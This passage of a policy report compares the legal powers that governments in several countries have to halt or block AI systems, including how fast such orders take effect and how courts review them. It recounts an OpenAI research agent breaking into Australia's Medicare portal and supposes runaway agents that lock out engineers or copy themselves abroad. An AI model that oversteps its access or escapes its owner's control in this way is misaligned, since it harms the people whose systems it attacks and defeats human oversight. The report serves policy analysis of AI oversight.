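The most useful part for a halt order is a new power for the secretary of state to direct a regulated company to do something or stop doing it by a deadline. The government describes the power in its factsheet *Power to direct regulated entities*, updated in March 2026. The minister must consider that an actual or threatened compromise of a relevant computer system puts national security at risk, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. The minister normally consults the company first and gives Parliament a copy of the direction, but can skip either step for national security reasons. Companies that disobey face fines of up to £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 a day if they continue.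 A company can ask a court to review the direction.

A minister could clearly direct a data center to disconnect a server that foreign hackers had taken over. It is less clear that the power would cover a customer's AI agent attacking someone else, because the data center's own systems would be working normally and the compromised systems would belong to a hospital or a water company. The government would argue that the attack on the hospital counts as the compromise and that a direction to the data center is the way to end it. The factsheet's wording allows that reading, but its one hypothetical example is about a hostile state inside the network of the company receiving the direction.

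It is also doubtful whether the bill covers AI developers. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding AI products to its list of digital services to find out whether generative models were already covered. Separately, the government proposed a new power to give "vendor-related directions" where national security is at risk. Ministers already have a similar power over telecoms companies, which they used in 2022 to order the removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The deadline for removing it from 5G networks was the end of 2027, which suggests that such a power could be used to phase out a foreign supplier's model but not to stop it quickly.

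The October changes focused more on learning from incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment, tabled on October 19, to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Martin (2026) reported in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee still considered the bill too weak on security standards. Even after the bill passes, ministers will need to make further regulations to bring the direction power into force. That power would still be narrower than the express AI shutdown power in a proposed British amendment.

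### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's is the only one of these emergency laws that courts have examined in detail after a government used it. Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, under which the cabinet's proclamation was conclusive proof that an emergency existed. The 1988 Act requires the cabinet to have reasonable grounds to believe an emergency exists, and judges can check whether it did. American courts, by contrast, often refuse to question whether there is an emergency.

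Canada's Emergencies Act covers four kinds of emergency: public welfare, public order, international and war. A national emergency must be urgent, temporary and critical. It must either seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceed a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty and security. In both cases, other federal laws must be inadequate to deal with it. Within seven sitting days of declaring an emergency, the cabinet must ask Parliament to confirm the declaration, and either House can end the emergency by voting no.

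#### The 2022 declaration

The government used the Act for the first time on February 14, 2022. Protesters against coronavirus rules had occupied downtown Ottawa with trucks since late January and blockaded border crossings. The emergency orders banned certain assemblies and made banks freeze the assets of designated people, according to Mondaq's *Freedom convoy Federal Court of Appeal upholds finding of no emergency*. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

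The bank orders are a useful model for AI. The government made private companies cut off particular customers, without taking over the companies or first proving a case against each customer in court. It could order cloud companies to suspend a named account in the same way.

A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the cabinet had met the legal test, but the Federal Court ruled against the government in January 2024. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling on January 16, 2026, in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*. It found that the declaration was unreasonable and that parts of the orders violated the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches.

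The appeal judges focused on what counts as a threat to Canada's security. Parliament took the definition from the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), and the government relied on the part about serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The judges held that violence against people must involve at least bodily harm. They accepted that destroying infrastructure that supplies energy to homes and industry could be serious violence against property, but purely economic disruption could not.

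They also found the evidence insufficient. CSIS had assessed that the protests did not meet the definition. A senior official asked for another assessment on the day of the declaration, but nobody finished one before the government acted. The memorandum recommending the declaration to the prime minister had warned that its conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge."

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil-liberties groups (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026). The last written arguments are due in May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date. Until it rules, the appeal court's reading of the Act stands.

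#### What the rulings mean for an AI system

The requirement of a political, religious or ideological purpose is the biggest obstacle. An agent that breaks into hospitals because it is pursuing a badly specified task has no such purpose, and neither does the firm that lost control of it. The government could rely on this part of the definition if an extremist group were directing the agent, or on other parts if a foreign state were behind the attack. Officials might suspect either in the first hours, but suspicion would not meet the appeal court's standard of credible and compelling information.

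The property ruling could also make it harder to use emergency powers against an AI system. The government had argued that making infrastructure unusable is as dangerous as damaging it, but the judges refused to apply that reasoning to the blockades. Most cyberattacks leave the machines physically intact. An AI agent that burned out power-station turbines would be close to the judges' own example of serious violence, but one that froze a bank's records would look more like economic disruption.

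Technical advice would matter in the same way as CSIS's advice. If a Canadian testing body judged a model's safeguards to be strong, as its US counterpart did with Fable, and the cabinet halted the model anyway, a court would probably want the cabinet to explain its decision.

The public welfare part of the Act may fit a runaway agent better. It covers fires, floods, disease and accidents, and does not require violence or a political purpose. The cabinet would have to show that the accident had caused or might cause danger to life or property, social disruption or a breakdown in essential services. It could then requisition servers, or order qualified people to provide essential services, for up to 90 days. No court has decided whether software that escapes its owner's control is an accident, but the word describes case 2 more accurately than "violence" does.

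Canada's Bill C-8, introduced in June 2025, would let the cabinet direct operators of vital systems to protect them from cyber threats. The vital systems listed in the bill as introduced are telecoms, banking, federally regulated transport, nuclear power, and pipelines and power lines that cross provincial or national borders. Data centers and cloud computing are not listed, so a direction to halt an AI system would have to go to the companies under attack or the carriers connecting the system.

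### Australia's ladder of interventions

Australia wrote its strongest infrastructure powers for a company that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with a cyberattack. They are in Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament added in 2021. The minister for home affairs can authorize three increasingly forceful steps:

1. An information direction makes a company tell the government what is happening in its systems.
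2. An action direction orders it to do something or refrain from doing it. Disobeying is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.
3. An intervention request brings in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its staff can enter the company's systems, change or delete data, alter how a computer works, or disconnect it.

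The secretary of the home affairs department has to apply for each authorization. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has affected, is affecting or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset, and that there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no other Australian regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

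An action direction also has to be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible, and the minister must find that the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly on its own. Before the ASD can step in, the minister must conclude that an action direction would not be enough, and the prime minister and the defense minister must agree. Ministers can agree orally if the matter is urgent. An authorization lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can issue another.

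The company has few ways to object. The minister must normally consult it about an action direction or intervention, unless the delay would make the response less effective. Parliament exempted these decisions from the statute that ordinarily lets people challenge official decisions and gives them a right to written reasons. A company can still ask the Federal Court or the High Court to rule that a decision was unlawful, but the judges cannot substitute their own view of the danger.

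The orders can extend beyond the company under attack, a point Britain's bill leaves open. If an agent were attacking a major hospital from a commercial data center in Sydney, the hospital would be the critical asset, but the minister could authorize directions to the data center because it belongs to a sector the Act covers. The Australian Act bars offensive cyber action against whoever is responsible for an incident, but stopping machines in the data center is closer to cleaning up a compromised network than to hacking back.

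### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, an obvious test of these powers. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and texts released in Parliament. Early on June 19 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

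OpenAI recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for public security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, or that it kept access to the server.

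The infrastructure Act could not have been used to halt the agent, because the run had ended months before officials heard of it. Even with a warning on June 19, ministers would have struggled to show that the loss of some statistical data risked serious harm to the country's stability. The portal was probably not a critical infrastructure asset either, because the Act generally excludes assets that the federal government owns.

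The agent's location would have been the hardest problem. It ran on OpenAI's computers, presumably in the United States, and the Act does not cover assets outside Australia. Services Australia could have taken its own portal offline without any emergency power, which would have protected the data but left the agent free to try another website. This was a realistic possibility, because *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

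Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. A faster warning would have required a duty on the developer to report. Britain's bill would give regulated companies 24 hours to make a first report of a serious incident, but it isn't clear that such a duty would cover a developer whose agent broke into someone else's system. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

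### Japan's active cyber defense law

Japan's law goes furthest of the four. In May 2025 its parliament passed two linked acts on "active cyber defense", which let the state disable a computer used in an attack before the attack does serious damage. The power to disable computers was due to take effect by November 2026. Before the acts, the police and the armed forces could do little beyond defending their own networks and investigating afterwards.

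Specially designated police officers can act when they find a computer or program involved in an unlawful cyber operation and urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm to life, health or property. They can order the computer's administrator to take the necessary steps or take those steps themselves, which in practice would mean entering the machine remotely and stopping or deleting the harmful program.

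The prime minister can also send in the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, but only in response to an especially organized and planned attack by someone outside Japan on important computers, such as government or infrastructure systems, and only when there is a special need for the military's help. An attack by a runaway AI agent with no human behind it would probably not qualify. The police power does not obviously require anyone to have planned the attack, so it fits an AI system better.

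Officials must get advance approval from a new commission independent of the police and the military. If there is no time, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards, and it then checks whether the operation was lawful. This process is faster than going through the courts and gives an outside body a larger role than Australia does. However, the commission works largely in secret, and the owner of the disabled computer has no part in the approval.

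The police can also disable computers in other countries, after consulting the foreign minister. Japan could therefore act against an agent in Virginia that was attacking hospitals in Osaka, whereas Australia's infrastructure Act would not allow the equivalent. Such an operation could cause a diplomatic dispute. Japan's government has argued that international law permits these operations on grounds of necessity, but other governments may not agree when the server is on their territory. For an American server, calling the US government or the cloud company would usually be safer and possibly quicker.

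### The three test cases in four countries

Case 1 is the hosted US model whose developer disputes the danger. Because the developer and most of its servers are in the United States, these four governments could at most make the model unavailable in their own countries. Britain's emergency regulations are the broadest tool for this, but ministers would have to persuade both Houses of Parliament within a week that a disputed test result amounted to an imminent emergency. Canada would need proof of a threat that the developer, and perhaps the government's own advisers, denied. Australia could issue its directions only if an incident had happened or was imminent, and Japan's police could use their power only if a computer or program was already involved in an unlawful operation.

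These laws are much more useful in case 2, where a small firm has lost control of its agent, if the rented servers are inside the country. The cloud company might refuse to help, or the agent might have locked out the company's engineers too. Under Britain's bill, a company that refused a direction could be fined, but a fine wouldn't help if the company couldn't act, and the power does not let officials halt the agent themselves. British emergency regulations could let officials take over the site if the agent threatened serious harm, though ministers would have to write the regulations during the crisis.

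Australian law is clearest for an operator in either position. The minister could order the cloud company to shut down the agent and, if that failed, send in the Australian Signals Directorate with the agreement of two other ministers. The agent would have to be endangering critical infrastructure, so one that was only stealing from small businesses might not be covered. Japan's police could order the company to act or disable the servers themselves, without having to show that infrastructure was at risk. Canada's cabinet could requisition the servers in a public welfare emergency, but it would first have to declare a national emergency and defend an untested reading of the word "accident".

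Most of these powers would not reach an agent that moved abroad. If it copied itself from Sydney to Singapore, the ASD would lose its authority under the infrastructure Act. Japan's police could in principle pursue it from server to server, but they would have to find each new server and then get approval or claim there was no time to ask.

In case 3, the foreign model whose weights anyone can download, all four governments could take some action against companies hosting the model on their territory if it had already caused serious harm. Britain's vendor directions, if they become law in a suitable form, might also let ministers keep a foreign developer's model out of essential services. Australia and Japan could disable a copy that was carrying out an attack, but the other copies, on the computers of people who had done nothing wrong, would keep working.

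## Orders that block an AI service inside one country

Many governments that decide an AI model is dangerous will find that it runs on servers in another country. Japan's police may be able to disable a computer abroad, but few other officials have that authority. A government can usually still issue a blocking order, which makes an online service unavailable inside its own borders without stopping it elsewhere. Since 2023 several governments have issued such orders against chatbots, mostly over privacy or sexual images.

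### How a block works

Officials can order the provider to stop serving people in the country. The provider uses each visitor's internet address, which gives a rough location, to block those in that country. This is inexpensive and precise, but it works only if the provider obeys.

If the AI service doesn't comply with an order, officials can turn to the companies that connect users to it. Carriers can stop their directories from translating the service's domain name into a numerical address, or refuse to carry traffic to that address. Some users will get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Blocking a numerical address can also cut off unrelated sites on the same servers. App stores can remove the app, but people who have already installed it keep it.

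With any of these methods, the model keeps running and people in other countries can still use it. A block also stops only requests from local users, so it wouldn't stop an AI agent on a foreign server from attacking the country's hospitals. Carriers could filter out traffic from the agent's known addresses, but the agent could rent a server with a new one.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can hardly answer people without processing data about them, so in practice the order required OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT in Italy.

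The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban data processing, temporarily or permanently, without an emergency. The only emergency procedure the Garante used was an internal rule for urgent cases, which let its president, Pasquale Stanzione, adopt the order alone. A four-member panel normally makes such decisions. The order would lapse unless the panel confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023), and the panel did so on April 8. A critic on the mailing list of Nexa, an Italian internet research center, objected that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent for the panel to meet first.

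The order took effect on March 31, when OpenAI received it. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the company then blocked users in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to protect users' data or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual global revenue. An Associated Press report carried by infonews.ca said the order was unlikely to affect other companies' products that used the same technology under license, such as Microsoft's Bing. Italians could therefore probably still use OpenAI's technology through Microsoft.

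The order covered people located in Italy, whatever their citizenship, so OpenAI could comply by closing its service only in Italy. Anthropic did not have that option in June 2026 because the order it received depended on nationality.

OpenAI's managers met the panel by video on April 5. In Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the block once OpenAI met the first seven, which it had to do by April 30. OpenAI had to:

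- explain how it used people's data to train its models
- let people object to that use, and correct or erase false information about themselves
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal justification for training on their data
- ask users in Italy their age and turn away minors

The other two conditions, a plan for stronger age checks and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the block began. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes the changes OpenAI had made by then.

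None of the conditions dealt with dangerous abilities such as hacking, because the GDPR protects personal data. If a model helped people build weapons but handled personal data lawfully, the Garante would have no grounds to block it.

### The Rome judgment and the DeepSeek order

The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A judge in Rome annulled that decision in March 2026. The ruling (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) did not review the 2023 block, which OpenAI had not challenged in that case, but it makes a similar block harder to impose.

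Under the GDPR, a company whose only EU base is in one country answers mainly to that country's authority for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary, and the Irish authority recognized it on February 15, 2024, a few weeks after the Garante formally opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but Judge Damiana Colla ruled that because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should have passed the case to Ireland.

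The Garante would probably have to use Article 66 to block ChatGPT again. Colla cited this article as an exception for urgent cases, and it lets a national authority take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no EU base, so the Garante could act alone against it. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked DeepSeek for information. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

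This time all four members took part and reached a decision in two days. In *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), Garante privacy found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was inadequate and available only in English, that the company stored users' data in China, and that it had not appointed a representative in the EU. The authority again relied on Article 58(2)(f), but imposed a "definitive" limitation instead of a temporary one. Disobeying such an order is a crime in Italy.

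The Garante's order against DeepSeek had much less practical effect than the one against ChatGPT. The app had already gone from the app stores on the day the Garante issued the order, but people with accounts could still use the website. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and the Garante could not easily prosecute anyone in Hangzhou. The order also covered only data processing within DeepSeek's own service. An Italian company running the published weights on its own servers would be responsible for its own GDPR compliance and could continue if it complied.

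At EU level, the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider, under threat of fines, to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism lets the Commission require very large platforms to take temporary measures.

### The 2026 blocks of Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed the next day. An Indonesian official quoted in Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) said initial findings showed that Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photos of Indonesian residents.

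#### Indonesia

Indonesia's communications ministry acted under a 2020 ministerial regulation that forbids online services from containing or facilitating prohibited material. The power to cut off access comes from a 2016 amendment to the country's electronic information law. Journalists challenged that power in the Constitutional Court (*The Summary of the Decision of Case Number 81/PUU-XVIII/2020*), but the court upheld it in 2021. The ministry did not need to declare an emergency or ask a judge.

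The minister, Meutya Hafid, did not say which parts of Grok the ministry had blocked or for how long. *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* (Ashri, 2026) reports that when the newspaper Kompas tried Grok at 7 a.m. on Monday, both the website and the version inside X still answered questions, although only paying X subscribers could freely make and edit images. Many X users also complained that their direct messages had stopped working. The block was still incomplete, and it may have disrupted a service that nobody meant to block.

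The ministry lifted the block about three weeks later, after X committed in writing to prevent misuse and comply with Indonesian law. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that the ministry restored access conditionally and under strict supervision. According to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok*, the ministry would test the new safeguards and could cut access again.

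#### Malaysia

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent notices to X and to xAI, Grok's developer, on January 3 and 8, demanding effective safeguards against content that could break Malaysian law. It cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and offensive material online. X replied to each notice, but the commission found that the company was relying mainly on users to report bad images, according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC* (2026). The commission restricted access to Grok on January 11.

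The restriction lasted nearly two weeks. The regulator lifted it after meeting X's representatives, who said the safeguards were in place. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* quotes the regulator's statement that monitoring would continue. The regulator did not say what the safeguards were, so outsiders could not tell whether the block had made Grok safer.

Elon Musk responded to the two governments within weeks, although neither could have shut down Grok's servers. X presumably wanted to keep its users in both countries, and Kompas cites a count of 25.2 million accounts in Indonesia. A provider with no business in either country would have had much less reason to respond.

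### France's block without a specific statute

The clearest test of an emergency block that no specific law authorized was France's block of TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Riots broke out there on May 13, 2024, during a dispute over who could vote in local elections, and several people died. The next day Prime Minister Gabriel Attal decided to block TikTok across the territory because people were using it to spread calls for violence. The local telecommunications office helped carry out the block, which lasted from May 15 to May 29.

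The government also declared a state of emergency on May 15. France's 1955 emergency law lets the interior minister shut off online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but Attal's reasons did not involve terrorism. He relied on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French judges developed during the First World War. The doctrine lets officials take urgent steps that ordinary law does not provide for if those steps are indispensable.

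Civil-liberties groups and several residents asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the block. The judge refused on May 23. The court's *TikTok in New Caledonia* explains that the challengers had not shown immediate, concrete harm to themselves, that other social networks and the press remained available, and that the government had promised to lift the block once order returned. La Quadrature du Net, one of the challengers, complained in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* (2024) that TikTok stayed offline for more than 24 hours after the state of emergency ended.

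The full ruling came on April 1, 2025, ten months after the block had ended. Conseil d'État (2025) accepted that a prime minister can block an online service without a specific statute, even during a state of emergency that comes with its own blocking power. But the court set three conditions:

1. The block must be indispensable for dealing with particularly serious events.
2. There must be no technical measure immediately available that would restrict people's rights less.
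3. The block may last only as long as officials need to find such a measure and put it in place.

The judges annulled Attal's decision. They found that he had good reason to act, but that he had blocked the whole service for as long as the unrest lasted, without making the block depend on whether a narrower measure was possible.

The US Supreme Court ruled against Truman's steel seizure because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. French judges accepted that Attal could act without a statute but objected to how he did it. A later prime minister could therefore comply by setting an end date and recording the government's search for alternatives. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) argues that the French ruling could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers.

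The case for fully blocking an AI service would depend heavily on whether the provider cooperated. Grok's image tool caused the trouble in January 2026, and X could restrict it without switching off the rest of the chatbot. Under the French conditions, a government would have to request such a restriction as soon as it could. If the provider refused, a full block would be easier to justify, because carriers could not make the change themselves. Encryption prevents them from seeing what users ask a chatbot.

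### India's emergency rule

India has a standing procedure for such blocks, with a faster version for emergencies. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets the central government order carriers and other intermediaries to block public access to information online when it considers this necessary or expedient for one of a few listed reasons, including national security, defense and public order. The Act's definition of information includes software, so it could cover an AI model. Anyone who refuses to carry out an order risks up to seven years in prison.

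Under rules issued in 2009, a committee of officials normally considers each request and gives whoever published or hosts the material at least 48 hours to respond. In an emergency, the top civil servant in the information technology ministry can order the block at once, without a hearing. The case must then go to the committee within 48 hours, and if the committee does not support the block, the ministry must lift it.

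The committee's review offers limited protection. All its members are government officials, and the 48-hour deadline is only for putting the case before them. The rules allow up to seven working days to decide a request, so an emergency block could stay in force for a week or more before the committee decides. The rules also keep requests and orders confidential, which makes it difficult for users to challenge a block. The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015, partly because officials must give written reasons that a court can examine.

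India used this power against 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, on June 29, 2020. The order went to companies in India, so it did not matter whether TikTok's Chinese owner agreed. American courts stopped Trump's attempt to ban TikTok that year before it took effect, but India's ban is still in force.

An Indian official could probably use the emergency rule against a foreign AI service that was helping people attack the power grid. But Section 69A does not list obscenity or privacy as grounds for blocking, so Grok's images would have been a harder case. India's government wrote to X about them instead.

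The power covers only access "by the public", even when the servers are in India. The ministry could tell an Indian hosting company to make a model unavailable to outsiders, but the section doesn't cover switching off the machines, so the model's owner could keep running it privately.

### China's powers over networks and AI services

China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended effective January 1, 2026, allows temporary limits on network communications in specified areas. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve these limits, and they must be necessary to protect national security and public order and to handle a major sudden public-security incident. The law sets no maximum length. In 2009, before this law existed, the authorities cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after deadly riots.

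It is unclear whether a runaway AI agent would meet this test. China's emergency law lists public-security incidents separately from accidents, and an agent that escaped its owner's control by mistake looks more like an accident. The distinction might not matter much in practice, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to challenge the State Council's interpretation.

China also has rules for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. If a provider breaks them and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. For a service offered from abroad, the national internet regulator can have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

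These rules give Beijing much more control over DeepSeek than Italy has, because DeepSeek's staff and offices are in China. Regulators could have the chatbot switched off for users everywhere. But the rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company uses internally. A suspension also could not recall weights already published.

### The three test cases under a national block

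A block works best in Case 1, the hosted US model whose developer disputes the danger. The developer probably wants to keep its customers in the country, so it is likely to obey first and argue afterwards, as OpenAI did in Italy. Officials still need a legal reason that fits the danger. A privacy authority could not act on a model's hacking ability alone, but India's ministry could cite national security. If the developer has its EU base in Ireland, an Italian order might last only three months. The model would stay available everywhere else, and hackers abroad could still use it against targets inside the country.

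A block is almost useless in case 2, where a small firm has lost control of its agent on rented US servers. The agent has no website for carriers to block and no local customers to lose. A government whose hospitals were under attack could have carriers refuse all traffic from the cloud company, but thousands of local businesses might depend on that company. Asking the cloud company to stop the agent would be faster and do less harm.

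In case 3, the foreign model whose weights anyone can download, officials could block the developer's chatbot and the main download sites, and order local hosting companies to take down their copies. They could not use European privacy law against someone running a copy at home, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities.

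## How fast halt orders take effect and how they can be challenged

Officials have used few of these powers against an AI system, so many of the times below come from the closest comparable case. All the times are counted from the order, or from the application to a judge, until the order took effect.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Shortest documented time to take effect | Time to a court ruling | Route of review |
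|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Its own finding of a national-security risk | Under 5 hours (Anthropic, 2026) | No known ruling | Federal court, on limited grounds |
| IEEPA | President | Declared emergency over a foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property | Courts blocked the 2020 app bans first | 1 day after Commerce published the WeChat ban | Federal court |
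| Supply-chain rules | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable risk from a foreign adversary's technology | 30 days (Kaspersky, 2024) | No known ruling | Federal court |
| DPA | President, usually through Commerce | National defense need | No AI halt order | None | Federal court |
| Section 706 | President | War or threat of war (wires), national emergency (radio) | No AI halt order | None | Federal court |
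| Seizure warrant or restraining order | Judge, at the request of prosecutors or the FTC | Probable cause of a crime, or a likely violation | 1 day (Coreflood, 2011) | The judge rules first | Later hearing in the same court |
| Grid security order | Energy secretary, after the president declares an emergency | Threat to the power grid | No data center cutoff | None | Federal court |
| FDA or FAA emergency order | The agency | Probable serious harm, or an air-safety emergency | Same day (Boeing 737 Max, 2019) | No known ruling | Agency hearing or safety-board review, then federal court |
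| Permit suspension | California DMV | Unsafe vehicles or an imminent hazard | Same day (Cruise, 2023) | Cruise did not appeal | DMV hearing, then state court |
| State emergency order | Governor | Disaster or extreme peril | Almost immediate (California, 2020) | A 2021 ruling upheld the power to make new rules | State or federal court |
| British emergency regulations and orders to carriers | Ministers | Serious damage, or a threat to public safety or national security | No known use | None | Courts, and Parliament for regulations |
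| Canada's Emergencies Act | Cabinet | National emergency that other laws cannot handle | Within days (bank freezes, 2022) | 23 months | Federal Court and Parliament |
| Australia's infrastructure powers | Home affairs minister | Cyber incident with a risk of serious national harm | No known use | None | Federal Court or High Court, on legality only |
| Japan's cyber defense law | Police, with a commission's approval | Unlawful cyber operation that threatens serious harm | No known use | None | Independent commission |
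| National block or suspension of a service | Regulators or ministers | Privacy breach, illegal content or a security threat, depending on the country | 1 day (ChatGPT in Italy, 2023) | 8 days for an interim ruling (New Caledonia, 2024) | National courts, or an official committee in India |

The fastest orders usually come from officials who don't need anyone else's consent. But the judge in the Coreflood case took only a day to rule, because the botnet's unknown operators were not there to argue.

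### The gap between 35 seconds and a legal order

A developer can stop its own systems much faster than a government can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the company's safety measures for new models, including a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how this system tracks every research job that runs a model and works alongside the company's monitoring for misbehavior. OpenAI designed the system to stop model output even if Control Room itself fails.

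The 35 seconds start when someone at OpenAI decides to intervene. The figure also covers research jobs, not public products such as ChatGPT. A government order has to go through five steps, and only the last resembles what OpenAI timed:

1. Detecting the problem. OpenAI took 54 days to record that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal.
2. Agreeing on what to do. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list what officials may need to know first: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. In June, officials and Anthropic spent hours on this step without agreeing.
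3. Drafting the order. Almost three hours passed between the 2:30 p.m. deadline that Anthropic missed and Lutnick's letter. Drafting and legal checks may explain some of that time.
4. Serving it on the right company. An order to Anthropic would not stop the copies of Claude that the Pentagon uses. Anthropic cannot shut those down once it has delivered them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
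5. Complying. Anthropic did this in less than five hours.

A 35-second switch at Anthropic would have shortened only the last step in June. It would not have settled the two sides' disagreement over whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Preparation can shorten some of the other steps, as with California's two-minute emergency messages to driverless-car companies.

### What a US court can review

Most people who challenge a federal agency's decision use the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's legal authority or skips a required procedure. The president is not an agency under the Act, so someone challenging a presidential order normally sues the department that carries it out.

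Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the APA, including its provisions on court review. The exemption rules out an APA claim that the June order was arbitrary, even though Anthropic could make a strong case by showing that less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable. Commerce issued the TikTok ban under IEEPA, which has no such exemption, so in 2020 a judge could fault the department for not considering alternatives.

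#### Claims that survive the exemption

A company can still argue that Commerce had no statutory authority for its order, but the test is harder to meet than under the APA. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington applied that test to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The company had to show a clear violation of the statute, and it failed to win an injunction. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that this kind of claim rarely succeeds.

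This may change which part of the June order is easiest to challenge. Commerce's weakest premise was that using a model remotely counts as exporting it, but much of the evidence against that premise is in the department's own regulations and past opinions. The requirements for controlling an emerging technology are in the statute itself, so a court might more easily rule that Commerce had ignored them.

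Congress did not take away constitutional claims either. A developer or its users could argue that a halt violates free speech, as WeChat's users did successfully in 2020. A company could also claim that it was denied due process, usually because officials gave it no notice or chance to respond. Courts allow the government to act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards, so the dispute is often about whether there was an emergency.

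The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot lift the order. A developer whose model is offline still owns the weights and can sell access again later, so it would have as much difficulty as the owners of the wartime gold mines did in showing that the government took its property.

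#### Secret evidence and deference

Constitutional due process somewhat limits the government's power under IEEPA to show classified evidence only to the judge. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Barack Obama had ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind the order and respond to it.

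A developer might still never learn what worried officials most. For example, if a secret report described a hacker using the developer's model to attack a power station, the developer could not check whether another model would have given the same help.

Judges also tend to defer to officials' predictions about national security, but they defer less to officials' readings of a statute. That is another reason to argue that a halt order exceeds the statute instead of disputing how dangerous the model is.

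#### Interim relief

A judge deciding whether to suspend an order considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later ruling cannot repair, how that harm compares with the harm a suspension would cause the other side, and what the public interest requires. A judge can sometimes decide within a day but usually wants to hear from the government first.

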